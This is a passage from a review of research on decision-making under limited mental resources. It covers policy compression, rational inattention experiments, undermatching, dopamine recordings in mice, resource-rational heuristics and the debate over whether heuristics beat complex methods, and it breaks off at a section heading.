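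Ortega and Stocker fitted the version of the formula with a prior distribution over answers, which they took from each person's overall choices, and let β depend on the time allowed. The model's choice probabilities differed from the real ones by an average of 0.035 bits (KL divergence), compared with 0.050 bits without the prior. β rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time. Both versions inferred the value of every answer to every puzzle from the same choices they were fitted to, so a small error alone is weak evidence for either. The difference between them is more informative. As time runs out, the version without the prior (softmax) has to approach a random choice among eight answers, whereas people favoured the answer that had been right most often and, to a lesser extent, all black or all white.

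The puzzles stayed on the screen, so people lacked time to compute the answer. The formula fits here as well as it does in the picture task, so a good fit can't show whether computation or the use of information limits people's choices.

### Following rewards too loosely

Animals that choose repeatedly between sources of food tend to divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they collect from each. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein called this the matching law. Researchers have found this pattern in pigeons, rats, monkeys and people, but they usually choose the richer source less often than the law predicts. If one of two feeders supplies 75% of the rewards, for example, an animal might visit it only 65% of the time. This is called undermatching, and *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that the animal often gets less food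 as a result.

Bari and Gershman argued in 2023 that undermatching is a consequence of policy compression. Suppose two feeders take turns being the richer one. An animal can follow these changes only if its choices depend on which period it is in, and that takes information. Over the whole session it visits each feeder about half the time. A compressed policy shifts choices towards those overall frequencies, so in each period they are closer to half and half than matching requires. In this balanced setting, compression can't make the animal choose the richer side too often. *Policy compression*, the abstract of a talk, extends the argument towards psychiatric illness.

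Other explanations need no limit on information. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, calculated the best policy for an agent visiting sites that empty and refill. A site might refill some time after someone takes the food, refill on its own schedule, or start refilling again from the beginning after every visit. If all the sites refill in the same way, the best policy matches in a wide range of environments. If they refill in different ways, it can undermatch or overmatch.

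In many laboratory tasks both options refill in the same way, so this analysis does not explain the usual undermatching. But experimenters also change the reward rates without warning, which gives an animal reason to rely on more than its latest rewards. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* attributes monkeys' undermatching in such a task to learning over several timescales at once. If an animal gives some weight to the distant past, it averages over earlier periods, which pulls its choices towards half and half, as compression does. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by signalling each change clearly. The animal would then not need to learn the new rates from experience, but it would still have to make its choices depend on the signal.

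### Counting red balls

Economists began with a more general question, whether some cost of information could make people's choices the best available. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out how to test this from choices alone. Choices pass the test if no other choice would give a higher average reward, given what the person has evidently learned, and if the person couldn't increase their total reward by swapping the attention they gave to different problems.

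Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these conditions on students who looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen. The number of red balls determined which choice paid. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and be certain, but very few did. Everyone had to stay until the last person finished, so rushing didn't let anyone leave early. Dean and Neligh ran four experiments, which tested increasingly specific predictions.

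In the first experiment, the screen was equally likely to hold 49 or 51 red balls. One option gave 50 points either way. Another gave, for instance, 40 points for 49 red balls and 55 for 51. Looking closely could gain someone at most 5 points, so the sensible choice was the sure 50. Dean and Neligh then added an option that gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth looking closely, and anyone who found 51 red balls would do best to choose the option that gave 55. Adding the new option should therefore make an old one more popular, as Matějka and McKay had shown it could, and people did choose the old one more often. This can't happen in theories where people see the screen equally well whatever is at stake, or where they simply choose with random noise.

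The second experiment varied the payment for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points, and each point added to the chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose with the payment, and 81% of people did not significantly violate either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. Dean and Neligh conclude that the rise in accuracy rules out a fixed cap on information.

The formula's assumption of a constant penalty per bit of information also fails. With two equally likely states, the formula makes the logarithm of the odds of being right proportional to the payment. Someone who is right 60% of the time for 40 points should be right 72% of the time for 95 points and only 51% for 5. People's accuracy typically changed less with payment than this. Caplin and Dean found the same weak response in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*. A penalty per bit that rises with the amount of information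 predicts this pattern. Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a quadratic penalty on policy complexity fitted their participants best.

The third experiment changed how likely each state was beforehand. Mutual information predicts an odd pattern. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time when the two states are equally likely. If one state's probability rises to 60%, the person should still be right 70% of the time whichever option they choose, but should choose the likelier one 75% of the time. If it rises to 75% or more, they should stop looking and always choose that option. Dean and Neligh found mixed support for this pattern. However, people seldom neglected the changed odds, although earlier research on judgment suggests they might.

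The formula failed most clearly in the fourth experiment. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 different values centred on 50, and people earned $10 for saying correctly which half of the range it fell in. Every number in the same half paid the same, so the formula implies that people should be as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60, but they were much more accurate with 60. Mutual information measures how many distinctions a person makes, but not how hard each one is. Dean and Neligh got the best fit from a cost function that depends on how similar two states are and allows a more flexible response to payment.

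This failure matters a great deal for any task in which people or animals judge amounts, brightness or distance, but less for the picture tasks, where no two pictures look much alike.

### Mice, dopamine and the frontier

Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, looked for evidence of the information cost in the brain. Midbrain dopamine neurons respond strongly to a reward that is larger than expected and weakly to one that is fully expected, and many researchers think this signal drives learning. In the learning rule Lai and Gershman proposed, the information cost of the chosen action reduces the signal. If an animal takes an unusual action because the situation calls for it, its dopamine response should therefore be smaller than when it gets the same reward for a usual action.

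The data came from five mice in 55 sessions. A striped pattern, sometimes very faint, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earned water, and in each block of trials, correct answers on one side earned twice as much as on the other. An optical fibre recorded the activity of the dopamine neurons. After Gershman and Lak accounted for the amount of water and the average reward for that action with that pattern, the dopamine response was smaller when the action had a higher information cost. Leaving out the information cost made the fit worse by 228 points on the Bayesian information criterion, where a difference of 10 points counts as strong evidence.

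The result is a correlation, and the cost also varies with other things. It was correlated with the amount of water (0.53), and it is high when a mouse sees the pattern clearly and so has good reason to expect its reward. Gershman and Lak's correction uses the average reward for each pattern, so it can't account for how well the mouse saw the pattern on a given trial. Part of the smaller response could therefore reflect the mouse's confidence.

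The study also has the problem that Dean and Neligh found with the balls. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the pattern on the left is faint or bold, so on rewards alone the formula would make the mouse equally accurate with both. Gershman and Lak allowed for some uncertainty about the pattern by blending the values of neighbouring contrast levels. In effect, they added by hand the similarity between situations, which is not part of mutual information.

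The mice earned close to the most possible for the bits they used, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. This is only limited support for the theory, because a chooser can get about that close without favouring frequent keys. In the earlier example with three pictures and two keys, the softmax chooser had no such tendency and earned 0.80 points per picture with 0.249 bits. That is 3% below 0.825 points, the most anyone can earn with that many bits. If each key were right equally often, the softmax chooser would earn the maximum.

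Researchers also take the budget in these comparisons from the behaviour they are testing. They estimate policy complexity from a person's choices, then ask whether those choices earn as much reward as that complexity allows. A careless person who could easily have done better will still pass if their carelessness wastes few bits. Being close to the frontier therefore shows that people or mice make good use of the information that reaches their actions, but not that anything prevented them from using more. Distance from the frontier is more informative, and Lai and Gershman report that most of their participants fell below it.

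Evidence for compression has to come from the pattern of choices. In the mice, removing the pull towards the more frequent side worsened the model's fit by 378 points. An ordinary softmax model with an added preference for one side would capture much of this effect, but that preference can be any size, while the compression formula sets its size from how often the mouse chooses each side.

In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024) asked people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike next. The chances stayed the same for 200 trials at a time, after people had watched 200 earlier strikes, so the best policy was to name the likelier rod every time. But people leaned towards the rod that had just been hit, and in some cases away from rods hit a few trials earlier. The researchers attribute both effects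 to a cost on holding precise beliefs, which makes old observations fade and keeps the beliefs drifting. A cost on policy complexity, by contrast, would discourage people from basing their choices on uninformative strikes.

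## Can heuristics be derived from a limited mental budget?

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues' predictions depended on what they charged for, and anyone who tries to derive heuristics from mental limits has to make the same choice. The usual starting point is a definition of the best heuristic, which Lieder writes as a formula:

h* = the h in H_B that maximizes E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ)]

H_B is the set of strategies that brain B can carry out. E[u(result)] is the average value to the person of the result of strategy h in a given environment. E[cost(t_h, ρ)] is the average opportunity cost, which is what the person gives up by using mental resources ρ for the time t_h that the strategy takes. The resource-rational heuristic for that brain in that environment is the strategy with the largest E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ)].

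Suppose someone can choose between two hotels in two ways. Looking at one review score takes 10 seconds and picks the better hotel 80% of the time. Reading all the reviews takes two minutes and picks it 90% of the time. If the person's time is worth €0.30 a minute, the quick way costs €0.05 and the thorough way €0.60. When the better hotel is worth €2 more than the other, the quick way earns €1.55 on average and the thorough way €1.20. When it is worth €20 more, the quick way earns €15.95 and the thorough way €17.40. The person should switch to the thorough way when the difference exceeds €5.50.

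Under this definition, the theorist must specify which strategies the brain can run and the penalty for using each one. If the theorist allows every possible policy and sets a penalty of 1/β for each bit of policy complexity, the result is the formula for policy compression. Changing the penalty leads to different heuristics.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, two psychologists who study heuristics, objected in 1999 that working out when to stop thinking can take as much computation as solving the original problem. Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, reply that the optimizing can happen long before the decision, through evolution or over a lifetime, which leaves little to compute at the moment of choice. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, suggest that people might do part of this optimizing by learning from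 experience to predict how well each strategy will do on a given kind of problem and how long it will take. People then pick the strategy with the best predicted balance. Lieder reports experiments in which people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less.

### A rule that is short to describe

Someone choosing between two films might go by the average rating alone, which psychologists call one-reason decision making. Its best-known form is take-the-best, in which the person goes through the features from the most to the least reliable and decides on the first one that separates the options. They might instead use equal weighting, counting the points in each film's favour and treating an Oscar and a famous director as equally important. Or they might give every feature its own weight and add up the weighted features.

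Earlier experiments disagreed about how often people use heuristics. In their review, Binz and colleagues found that people mostly relied on one reason when using information took money, time or memory. In one study, 72% of people used take-the-best when the researchers loaded their working memory, compared with 56% without the load. When all the information was free and visible, most people combined several features. Binz and colleagues wanted a theory that would predict which rule people use and when.

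They built it around an artificial task. Two options each have four numerical features, and a hidden weight on each feature determines, with some noise, which option wins. After every choice the player learns the winner. The weights stay the same for ten choices, and then a new task begins with new weights. The chance that option A wins is

P(A wins) = Φ(w·x / (√2 σ))

where x lists the differences between the two options' features, w lists the weights, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the function that turns a score into a probability under the normal distribution. A player who knew this structure would estimate all four weights from the results so far and choose by the weighted sum. Binz and colleagues call this player the ideal observer.

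The researchers trained a strategy instead of writing one by hand. They used a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. After each choice, the network takes in the features and the winner, updates its state, and estimates the four weights, which it uses to predict the next winner. Training on a very large number of tasks adjusts the network's connections. The connections then stay fixed, and the network learns the weights of a new task only through changes in its internal state. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

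The limit comes in as a charge during training, which minimizes

prediction error + (1/β) · D(q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ))

Here Θ stands for the connection strengths, q for their distribution after training, and p for a prior that favours connections of zero strength. The KL divergence between q and p measures how many bits it takes to describe the network. The penalty on each bit is 1/β here, though Binz and colleagues write this penalty as β. A high penalty leaves a network with few working connections, and therefore a simple procedure for learning which features matter.

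The strategy the network learns depends on what is known about the features in advance. If they always appear in order of importance, the top one carries the largest weight in every task, and the network needs to learn only how that feature relates to winning. Using the other three would take more connections and add less accuracy, so it decides by the top feature alone. If higher numbers are always better, adding up the features works even before any feedback, and the network weights them equally. If neither the order nor the direction is known, no fixed shortcut works in every task, and even a network penalized for its connections learns a separate weight for each feature.

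Binz and colleagues checked this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Four equal weights give 0, weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25, and a single non-zero weight gives 0.75, the maximum for four features. The coefficient for the network's estimated weights stayed near the maximum when the network was given the order of the features, stayed near 0 when it was given their directions, and spread over the whole range when it was given neither. A network trained on the same tasks without the limit leaned towards the heuristics only at the start of each task, then moved to unequal weights on several features as results came in. In this model, then, a heuristic requires both a helpful environment and a limit.

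They then gave the task to students at the University of Marburg, presenting it as a sports competition between aliens with numerical attributes. Each student played 30 tasks of ten choices and could win a €10 voucher for doing well.

| What the students knew | Students | Correct choices | Model that fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of importance of four features | 28 | 68% | One reason for 23 students |
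| That higher is better on four features | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting for all 24 |
| Nothing, with two features | 27 | 72% | Bounded network for 22 students |
| Nothing, with four features | 23 | 57% | Bounded network for 9, equal weighting for 6 |

For the first two rows, Binz and colleagues compared the heuristics with their rivals but left out the bounded network, because it makes nearly the same predictions as the heuristic it discovered. When they added the network, it fitted the pooled choices better than any other model in each of the first three experiments. Of the 28 students who knew the order of importance, 12 were fitted better by the network than by strict one-reason choice. The network described these 12 with a lower penalty per bit, as if they had more mental resources.

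Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The ideal observer in these comparisons doesn't use the hint about order or direction, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. An observer told that every weight was positive would also begin by roughly adding up the features, so beating an observer without that information doesn't prove that the students had limited resources. The network's advantage over equal weighting also came mostly from the first choice in each task, when the students already knew that high numbers were good but the equal-weighting model still had to learn this. A network with no resource limit would also have had this information.

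The students' consistency is stronger evidence. Those who began with one reason or with equal weighting stayed with it through all ten choices, while a network without the penalty drifts towards separate weights. The students also didn't improve from one task to the next, which fits the idea that they already had these rules. But the researchers had told them which feature mattered most or that higher was better, and some may have taken this as advice on how to choose.

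In the four-feature version without hints, only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, so Binz and colleagues cut the task to two features to get a usable result. They suspect that more practice would have helped. The theory had predicted weighted combinations in both versions, but the students managed them only in the two-feature one.

### Payoffs that cost money to see

The alien task showed all the numbers on the screen. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) instead hid the payoffs and charged people a fee for each one they uncovered. The player sees a grid with six gambles as columns and four possible outcomes as rows, along with the probability of each outcome. Clicking on a cell uncovers its payoff, and the player can stop at any time and pick a gamble. This method, called Mouselab, is useful because the clicks record what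 the person looked at and in what order.

Krueger and colleagues treat deciding as a sequence of smaller decisions. At each moment the player has a belief about the value of every gamble, and must either pay to uncover another payoff or stop and take the gamble that looks best. The best heuristic maximizes

E[value of the best-looking gamble at the end − λT]

where T is the number of clicks and λ is the fee for each.

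Suppose the four outcomes have probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and payoffs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 75 points. Before any click, all six gambles have an expected value of zero. Uncovering one gamble's payoff for the 80% outcome improves the choice by about 24 points on average, because the player can take that gamble if the payoff is good and another if it isn't. The same click on the 10% outcome adds only about 3 points. At 4 points a click, only payoffs for the 80% outcome are worth uncovering. If the player finds a payoff of 100 there, that gamble's expected value rises to 80 points. Checking the same outcome for another gamble would then add only about 2.5 points on average, so the player should stop.

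Calculations like this become unmanageable when clicks can build on one another in many ways. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that approximates the value of a click by combining three simpler estimates: the value of learning one more payoff, everything about one gamble, or everything about all of them. They ran it for 50 environments that differed in the size of the payoffs, the fee, and how far one outcome dominated the others. When they sorted the resulting click patterns into groups, they found four strategies.

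- Take-the-best uncovers the payoff of the most probable outcome for all six gambles and picks the highest.
- The weighted-additive strategy uncovers nearly everything and works out each gamble's expected value.
- SAT-TTB, a satisficing version of take-the-best, goes along the row for the most probable outcome and stops at the first payoff that is good enough.
- SAT-TTB+ starts on that row and then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

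Psychologists already knew take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy, and the computer search found the other two. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022) reviews an earlier study of 200 people in which SAT-TTB had appeared. Lieder reports that people used SAT-TTB very often where it was the best strategy.

Krueger and colleagues recruited 2,368 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each 20 choices in one of the 50 environments. The click patterns fell into the same four groups, plus a fifth in which people picked a gamble without looking at anything. People shifted between strategies mostly as the model did. They used take-the-best more when one outcome dominated, SAT-TTB more as the fee rose, and SAT-TTB+ more when the payoffs were large. Most of these shifts were small, with Cohen's d often below 0.2.

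The match was much poorer for single choices. People uncovered 3.8 fewer payoffs than the model on average and earned 57% as many points. Agreement between the strategy a person used and the one the model used on the same problem was only slightly above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.16 for the four main strategies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 17% of people gambled blindly on more than half of their choices, often when looking first would have been worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues estimate that choosing the wrong strategy accounts for 63% of the lost performance, and that blind gambling makes up more than half of that share.

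They also considered whether clicking takes effort that the fee leaves out, such as moving the mouse or taking in another number. Adding 2.1 points to the fee made the model look up as little as people did, but this explained only 23% of the gap, and they point out that people may simply look up less than they should. The earlier study had led Lieder to conclude that human decisions are at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), the published version of the larger study, still concludes that people generally make good use of their limited resources. That conclusion fits the kinds of strategy people use, but it overstates how well they choose among them.

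The experimenters set the fee in points that turned into money, so the results show that people economize on something expensive, which a theory with no mental limits would also predict. The results are evidence about the mind only if clicks stand in for steps of thought. Binz and colleagues cite a reason to doubt this. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch found in 2008 that people could combine many pieces of information very quickly when they could freely see it all at once, and argued that uncovering cells one by one makes people look more limited than they are.

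Another test is to compare people with different mental resources, since those with less should use simpler strategies. In some studies that Binz and colleagues review, older adults looked up less information and chose simpler rules than younger adults. However, *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* applied a resource-rational model to the choices of 60 younger and 62 older people on 105 problems and concluded that cognitive factors did not explain the age differences in strategy. Most of these problems had only two gambles with two outcomes each, so they may have been too easy to strain anyone's mental budget.

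### Estimates that stop too soon

People's estimates of a quantity drift towards a number they have just thought about, even if it is irrelevant. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this effect, called anchoring, one of their main examples of irrational judgment. Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others argue that it can result from a sensible use of time.

In their model, a person starts from the anchor and changes the estimate in small, partly random steps that tend towards more plausible values. After enough steps, 250 in Lieder's illustration, the estimates follow the distribution that the person's knowledge supports, whatever the anchor was. But each step takes time, and the early steps remove most of the error. The person should stop when the likely reduction in error from another step is not worth the time it takes.

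In a simplified version, every step halves the remaining gap. Someone estimating the length of a river starts 100 km above the figure they would reach after long thought. Each kilometre of error costs them 1 cent and each step costs 10 cents. The first three steps save 50, 25 and 12.5 cents. A fourth would save only 6.25 cents, so it isn't worth taking, and the estimate ends up 12.5 km too high. Another person with the same knowledge who starts 100 km too low ends up 12.5 km too low.

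If a step costs 20 cents, the best stopping point is 25 km from the target. If errors cost twice as much and steps still cost 10 cents, it is 6.25 km. The model therefore predicts that anchoring increases with the cost of time and decreases with the cost of errors, whether the anchor comes from someone else or from the person's own first guess. Lieder reports two experiments that confirmed both predictions. In simulations, the model also reproduced known effects of time pressure, alcohol, distraction and prior knowledge, and the larger bias that more extreme anchors produce.

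These results favour the idea that people adjust gradually and stop early, but they are weaker evidence on whether people stop at the best point. Anyone who adjusts step by step and sometimes stops too soon will show more anchoring when hurried and less when accuracy is rewarded, even if they always take half as many steps as they should. The model also takes the starting point as given. A person who knows that a number is irrelevant could save several steps by starting from a better one, and the effort of adjusting doesn't explain why they don't.

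Lieder applies similar reasoning to the availability bias, the tendency to overrate events that come to mind easily. Suppose a person judges an action by imagining a handful of possible outcomes. The best way to spend so few simulations, he shows, is to imagine outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) · |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is how likely the outcome is, u(o) is its utility, and ū is the average utility the person has experienced. A disaster with a 1% chance that lies 100 units from the average will then take up about half of the simulations if the ordinary outcome lies 1 unit from it. The person corrects for this oversampling afterwards, but a few simulations can't remove the distortion completely. As the model predicts, people overestimated how often events happen by more when they rated the events as more extreme.

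### Three budgets

Each derivation limits something different. Binz and colleagues limit the bits needed to describe a rule for learning, Krueger and colleagues limit the payoffs a person looks up, and Lieder limits the steps of adjustment. None of them limits policy complexity. Comparing three rules for the alien task shows how much the measures can differ.

| Rule | Numbers to look at | Weights to learn | Policy complexity |
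|---|---|---|---|
| One reason, with the order known | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Equal weighting, with the directions known | 8 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Weighted sum of four features | 8 | 4 | 1 bit |

The number of weights to learn is a rough measure of description length. Policy complexity is 1 bit in every row because each rule, followed without error, fully determines a choice between two aliens that are picked equally often. A limit on policy complexity therefore gives no reason to use either heuristic, since the weighted sum wins more often at the same complexity. Below 1 bit, the compression formula would make choices noisier, especially when the two aliens are closely matched, but it would not make people ignore a feature. A penalty on policy complexity would discourage anchoring, because an estimate that follows an irrelevant number uses information that does not increase reward.

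A limit on looking things up favours one-reason rules but never equal weighting, which requires reading every number on the screen. Binz and colleagues note that theories that build strategies from simpler computations produce one-reason rules easily but equal weighting only with difficulty. Unlike equal weighting, SAT-TTB+ saves clicks, but Krueger and colleagues found it the hardest of the four strategies to carry out correctly, and a person who needed short rules would have a reason to avoid it.

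Success with one of these budgets is therefore weak support for the others. The students who based their decisions on one reason could see every number for free, so their behaviour is not evidence about the cost of looking things up. When clicks were free, Krueger and colleagues' model usually uncovered almost everything, while people were more likely than the model to use SAT-TTB+, so they were saving something other than the fee.

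One result hints that the budgets are connected. In all three of the main experiments by Binz and colleagues, students whose choices fitted a network with a shorter description also answered faster, with rank correlations of about 0.4. This may be because short rules are quick to run or because people in a hurry use them. Neither Binz and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues tested the same people on more than one kind of budget, which would show whether people who use less of one budget also use less of the others.

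## Do heuristics ignore information because it is costly, or because ignoring it predicts better?

With every heuristic derived so far, a person gives up some accuracy to look up fewer payoffs or learn a shorter rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reject this premise in *Homo Heuristicus*. They argue that heuristics often predict better than methods that use all the information, so people "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if thinking took no effort.

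Gigerenzer's group, which calls its view ecological rationality, judges a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether it obeys the laws of logic and probability. On this view, the mind holds an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each of which suits some environments and fails in others.

### The contests

In the 1990s, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested how well take-the-best could judge which of two German cities has more people. It used simple facts as cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and ranked them by validity, the share of right answers a cue gives when it distinguishes between the two cities. Take-the-best did better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best-fitting weight for every cue, although the researchers had expected it to do slightly worse.

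Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the contest in 20 environments in 1999. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes these environments, which had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The questions included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The methods learned from some of the objects and then predicted the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the average results.

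| Method | Cues used per choice | Right on old cases | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (takes cues in random order, decides on the first that separates) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the old cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new ones, compared with four for take-the-best. Statisticians call this overfitting, which happens when a flexible method fits chance features of the old cases as if they were lasting patterns.

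Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is modest, and regression is not the most accurate alternative. On the same 20 problems, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tried a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days to compute. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three points of the network, so in this case the extra information and computation improved accuracy slightly.

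Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other complex learning programs on the city question. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton then noticed that the test had included the cities the methods learned from, which rewards overfitting. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best predicted best at every sample size.

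In some environments, ignoring cues does not reduce accuracy. Suppose the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so adding up the weighted cues always leads to the same choice as take-the-best. Gigerenzer and colleagues found weights that fall off this steeply in four of the 20 environments. Take-the-best's wins in the other environments need a different explanation.

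### Why estimated weights can mislead

Gigerenzer and Brighton take their explanation from statistics, where the average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the method's predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the chance variation that no method can predict.

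Suppose an extra bedroom adds €18,000 to the price of a house and a garden adds €4,000, while chance moves the price difference between any two houses up or down by €16,000. Ana and Ben don't know these figures, but they have seen two pairs of houses sold. In one pair, the house with the extra bedroom also had the garden, so the difference was €22,000 plus or minus €16,000. In the other pair, the house without the extra bedroom had the garden, so the difference was €14,000 plus or minus €16,000.

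Ana estimates a weight for each cue. Two weights can reproduce two observed differences exactly, so hers also reproduce the part due to chance. For a new pair in which one house has the extra bedroom and the other has the garden, she predicts that the larger house will sell for €30,000 more or €2,000 less, depending on chance in the earlier pair of this kind. Half the time, she names the wrong house as the more valuable. Ben ignores gardens and uses the average of the two differences as the value of the bedroom. His estimate is €34,000, €18,000 or €2,000, so he always names the larger house.

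Measured in thousands of euros, Ana's predictions have no bias and a variance of 256. Ben's have a bias of 4, or 16 when squared, and a variance of 128, for a total error of 144. After eight pairs of each kind, both have an error of 32. With more pairs, Ana does better, because her variance keeps shrinking towards zero while Ben's bias stays at 4.

Ben, however, knew from the start that bedrooms were the cue to trust. Take-the-best would have to learn this from the same two pairs. Whenever chance made the house with the garden sell for more, it would rank the garden first and go wrong exactly as often as Ana. Its success on real data therefore depends on the order of the cues being easier to learn than their weights. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the order is easier to learn, because a cue that is highly valid in one sample usually stays valid in the next.

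Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by changing only how take-the-best orders its cues. A more laborious version ranks each cue after allowing for its overlap with the cues already used. On the German cities, this extra work lowered accuracy to about the level of the complex programs. In two artificial environments, ignoring the overlap gave better predictions in one and worse predictions in the other, and almost all of the difference came from variance.

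Optimizing an investment portfolio requires far more estimates. Victor DeMiguel and two colleagues compared 14 optimization methods with the rule of splitting money equally among the options. The methods used ten years of stock data to predict the next month. Across seven problems, the equal split ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and none of the 14 methods consistently beat it.

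### Heuristics as very strong priors

What Ben knew about bedrooms was a prior belief. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that well-known heuristics amount to priors so strong that the data can't change them. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ (y − w·x)² + θ Σ w²

For each pair, x lists which option each cue favours and y records which option won. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the old cases. The second penalizes large weights, with strength θ. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. When θ is zero, the result is ordinary regression.

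Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person knows the direction of each cue, for instance that a garden never lowers the price. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more alike, because the data that would distinguish them have less influence. A choice between two options depends only on the relative size of the weights, so in the limit the person weights every cue equally.

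Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses information in the data about how cues overlap. When this prior is at full strength, each cue counts according to its own validity. Parpart and colleagues then add a rule to follow whichever cue most strongly favors one option. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but the added rule is why it relies on a single cue.

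They reran the contests in the 20 environments with priors ranging from none to one so strong that the model becomes the heuristic. In all 20, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. When the models were given the directions of the cues, ordinary regression even beat equal weighting. The heuristics regained their advantage over regression only when every method had to learn the directions from the data. In the house-price data, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

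In the example of Ana and Ben, using part of the estimated value of a garden can predict better than using all of it or ignoring it. After eight pairs of each kind, Ana and Ben both have an error of 32, while someone who uses half of the estimate has an error of 24. The best fraction to use rises from one ninth after a single pair of each kind to four fifths after 32 pairs, and it is never zero as long as gardens add something to the price.

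To pick that fraction, however, a person must know roughly how much such cues tend to matter. A person has to choose a strength beforehand, whereas Parpart and colleagues found the best one by trying many and comparing how accurate each was on new cases. Their claim that discarding information is never optimal holds for someone who has the right prior and can compute without effort. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a compromise that shrinks the weights towards the values a heuristic would give them instead of towards zero, so that the heuristic is a starting point the data can correct.

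If a moderate prior predicts best, accuracy alone can't explain why anyone would discard a cue entirely. Parpart and colleagues see two possibilities. Combining all the cues with the right prior may take more computation than the brain can manage, in which case heuristics save effort. Or people may use all the cues but give some little weight, and heuristics describe their choices well only because both methods usually lead to the same choice.

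A simple rule can also approximate Bayesian inference. In an experiment reported in *The ABC of heuristics* (2026), people judged which parts of a device caused others to switch on, using only the timing. A model that approximates Bayesian inference from simple counts of events matched their judgments at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did.

### What people do when information is free

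In 2000, Arndt Bröder had people play a stock market game in which they could buy facts, or cues, about two companies before betting on one. Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, report that 65% of his players fitted take-the-best when the cues were expensive, but only about 15% did when they were cheap or free. In Newell and Shanks's first experiment, 16 people learned from 60 pairs of companies with all four cues shown, then made 120 choices in which each cue cost a penny and a right answer earned five or ten. People bought more cues when the cost was small relative to the prize. In this and two further experiments, many people kept buying cues after finding one that separated the companies, whereas take-the-best stops at that cue.

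Only three of the 16 looked up the cues in order of validity. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the training was too short, because it takes at least 100 trials to tell apart two of the cues, which had validities of 0.70 and 0.69. They also cite Robert Nosofsky and Bryan Bergert, who compared rival models person by person and concluded that the great majority of people used take-the-best.

Time pressure has an effect similar to that of money. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage asked people to pick the most profitable of four companies. A rule that adds up each company's advantages best described their choices when they had 50 seconds, but a rule that goes by the most valid cue described them best when they had 20 seconds.

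Another experiment favours ecological rationality. Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had people judge which of two companies deserved a loan, using six cues that cost nothing to look up. At first, about 30% of choices were consistent with take-the-best. Participants then began to learn the right answers. In one group, take-the-best was right about 90% of the time, and choices shifted towards it. In the other, a weighted sum of the cues was right about 90% of the time, and choices shifted away from take-the-best. The cues were free for both groups, so the difference must have come from which rule predicted well.

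Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review their own experiments. Across 11 conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its payoff relative to a weighted sum (a correlation of 0.83). But people tended to start by gathering all the information, and in one experiment 38% kept paying for a useless cue. Bröder and Newell also question whether weighing several cues takes more thought than following one. If they are right, money and time explain more of the use of one-reason rules than mental effort does.

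### How would a mind find the right heuristic?

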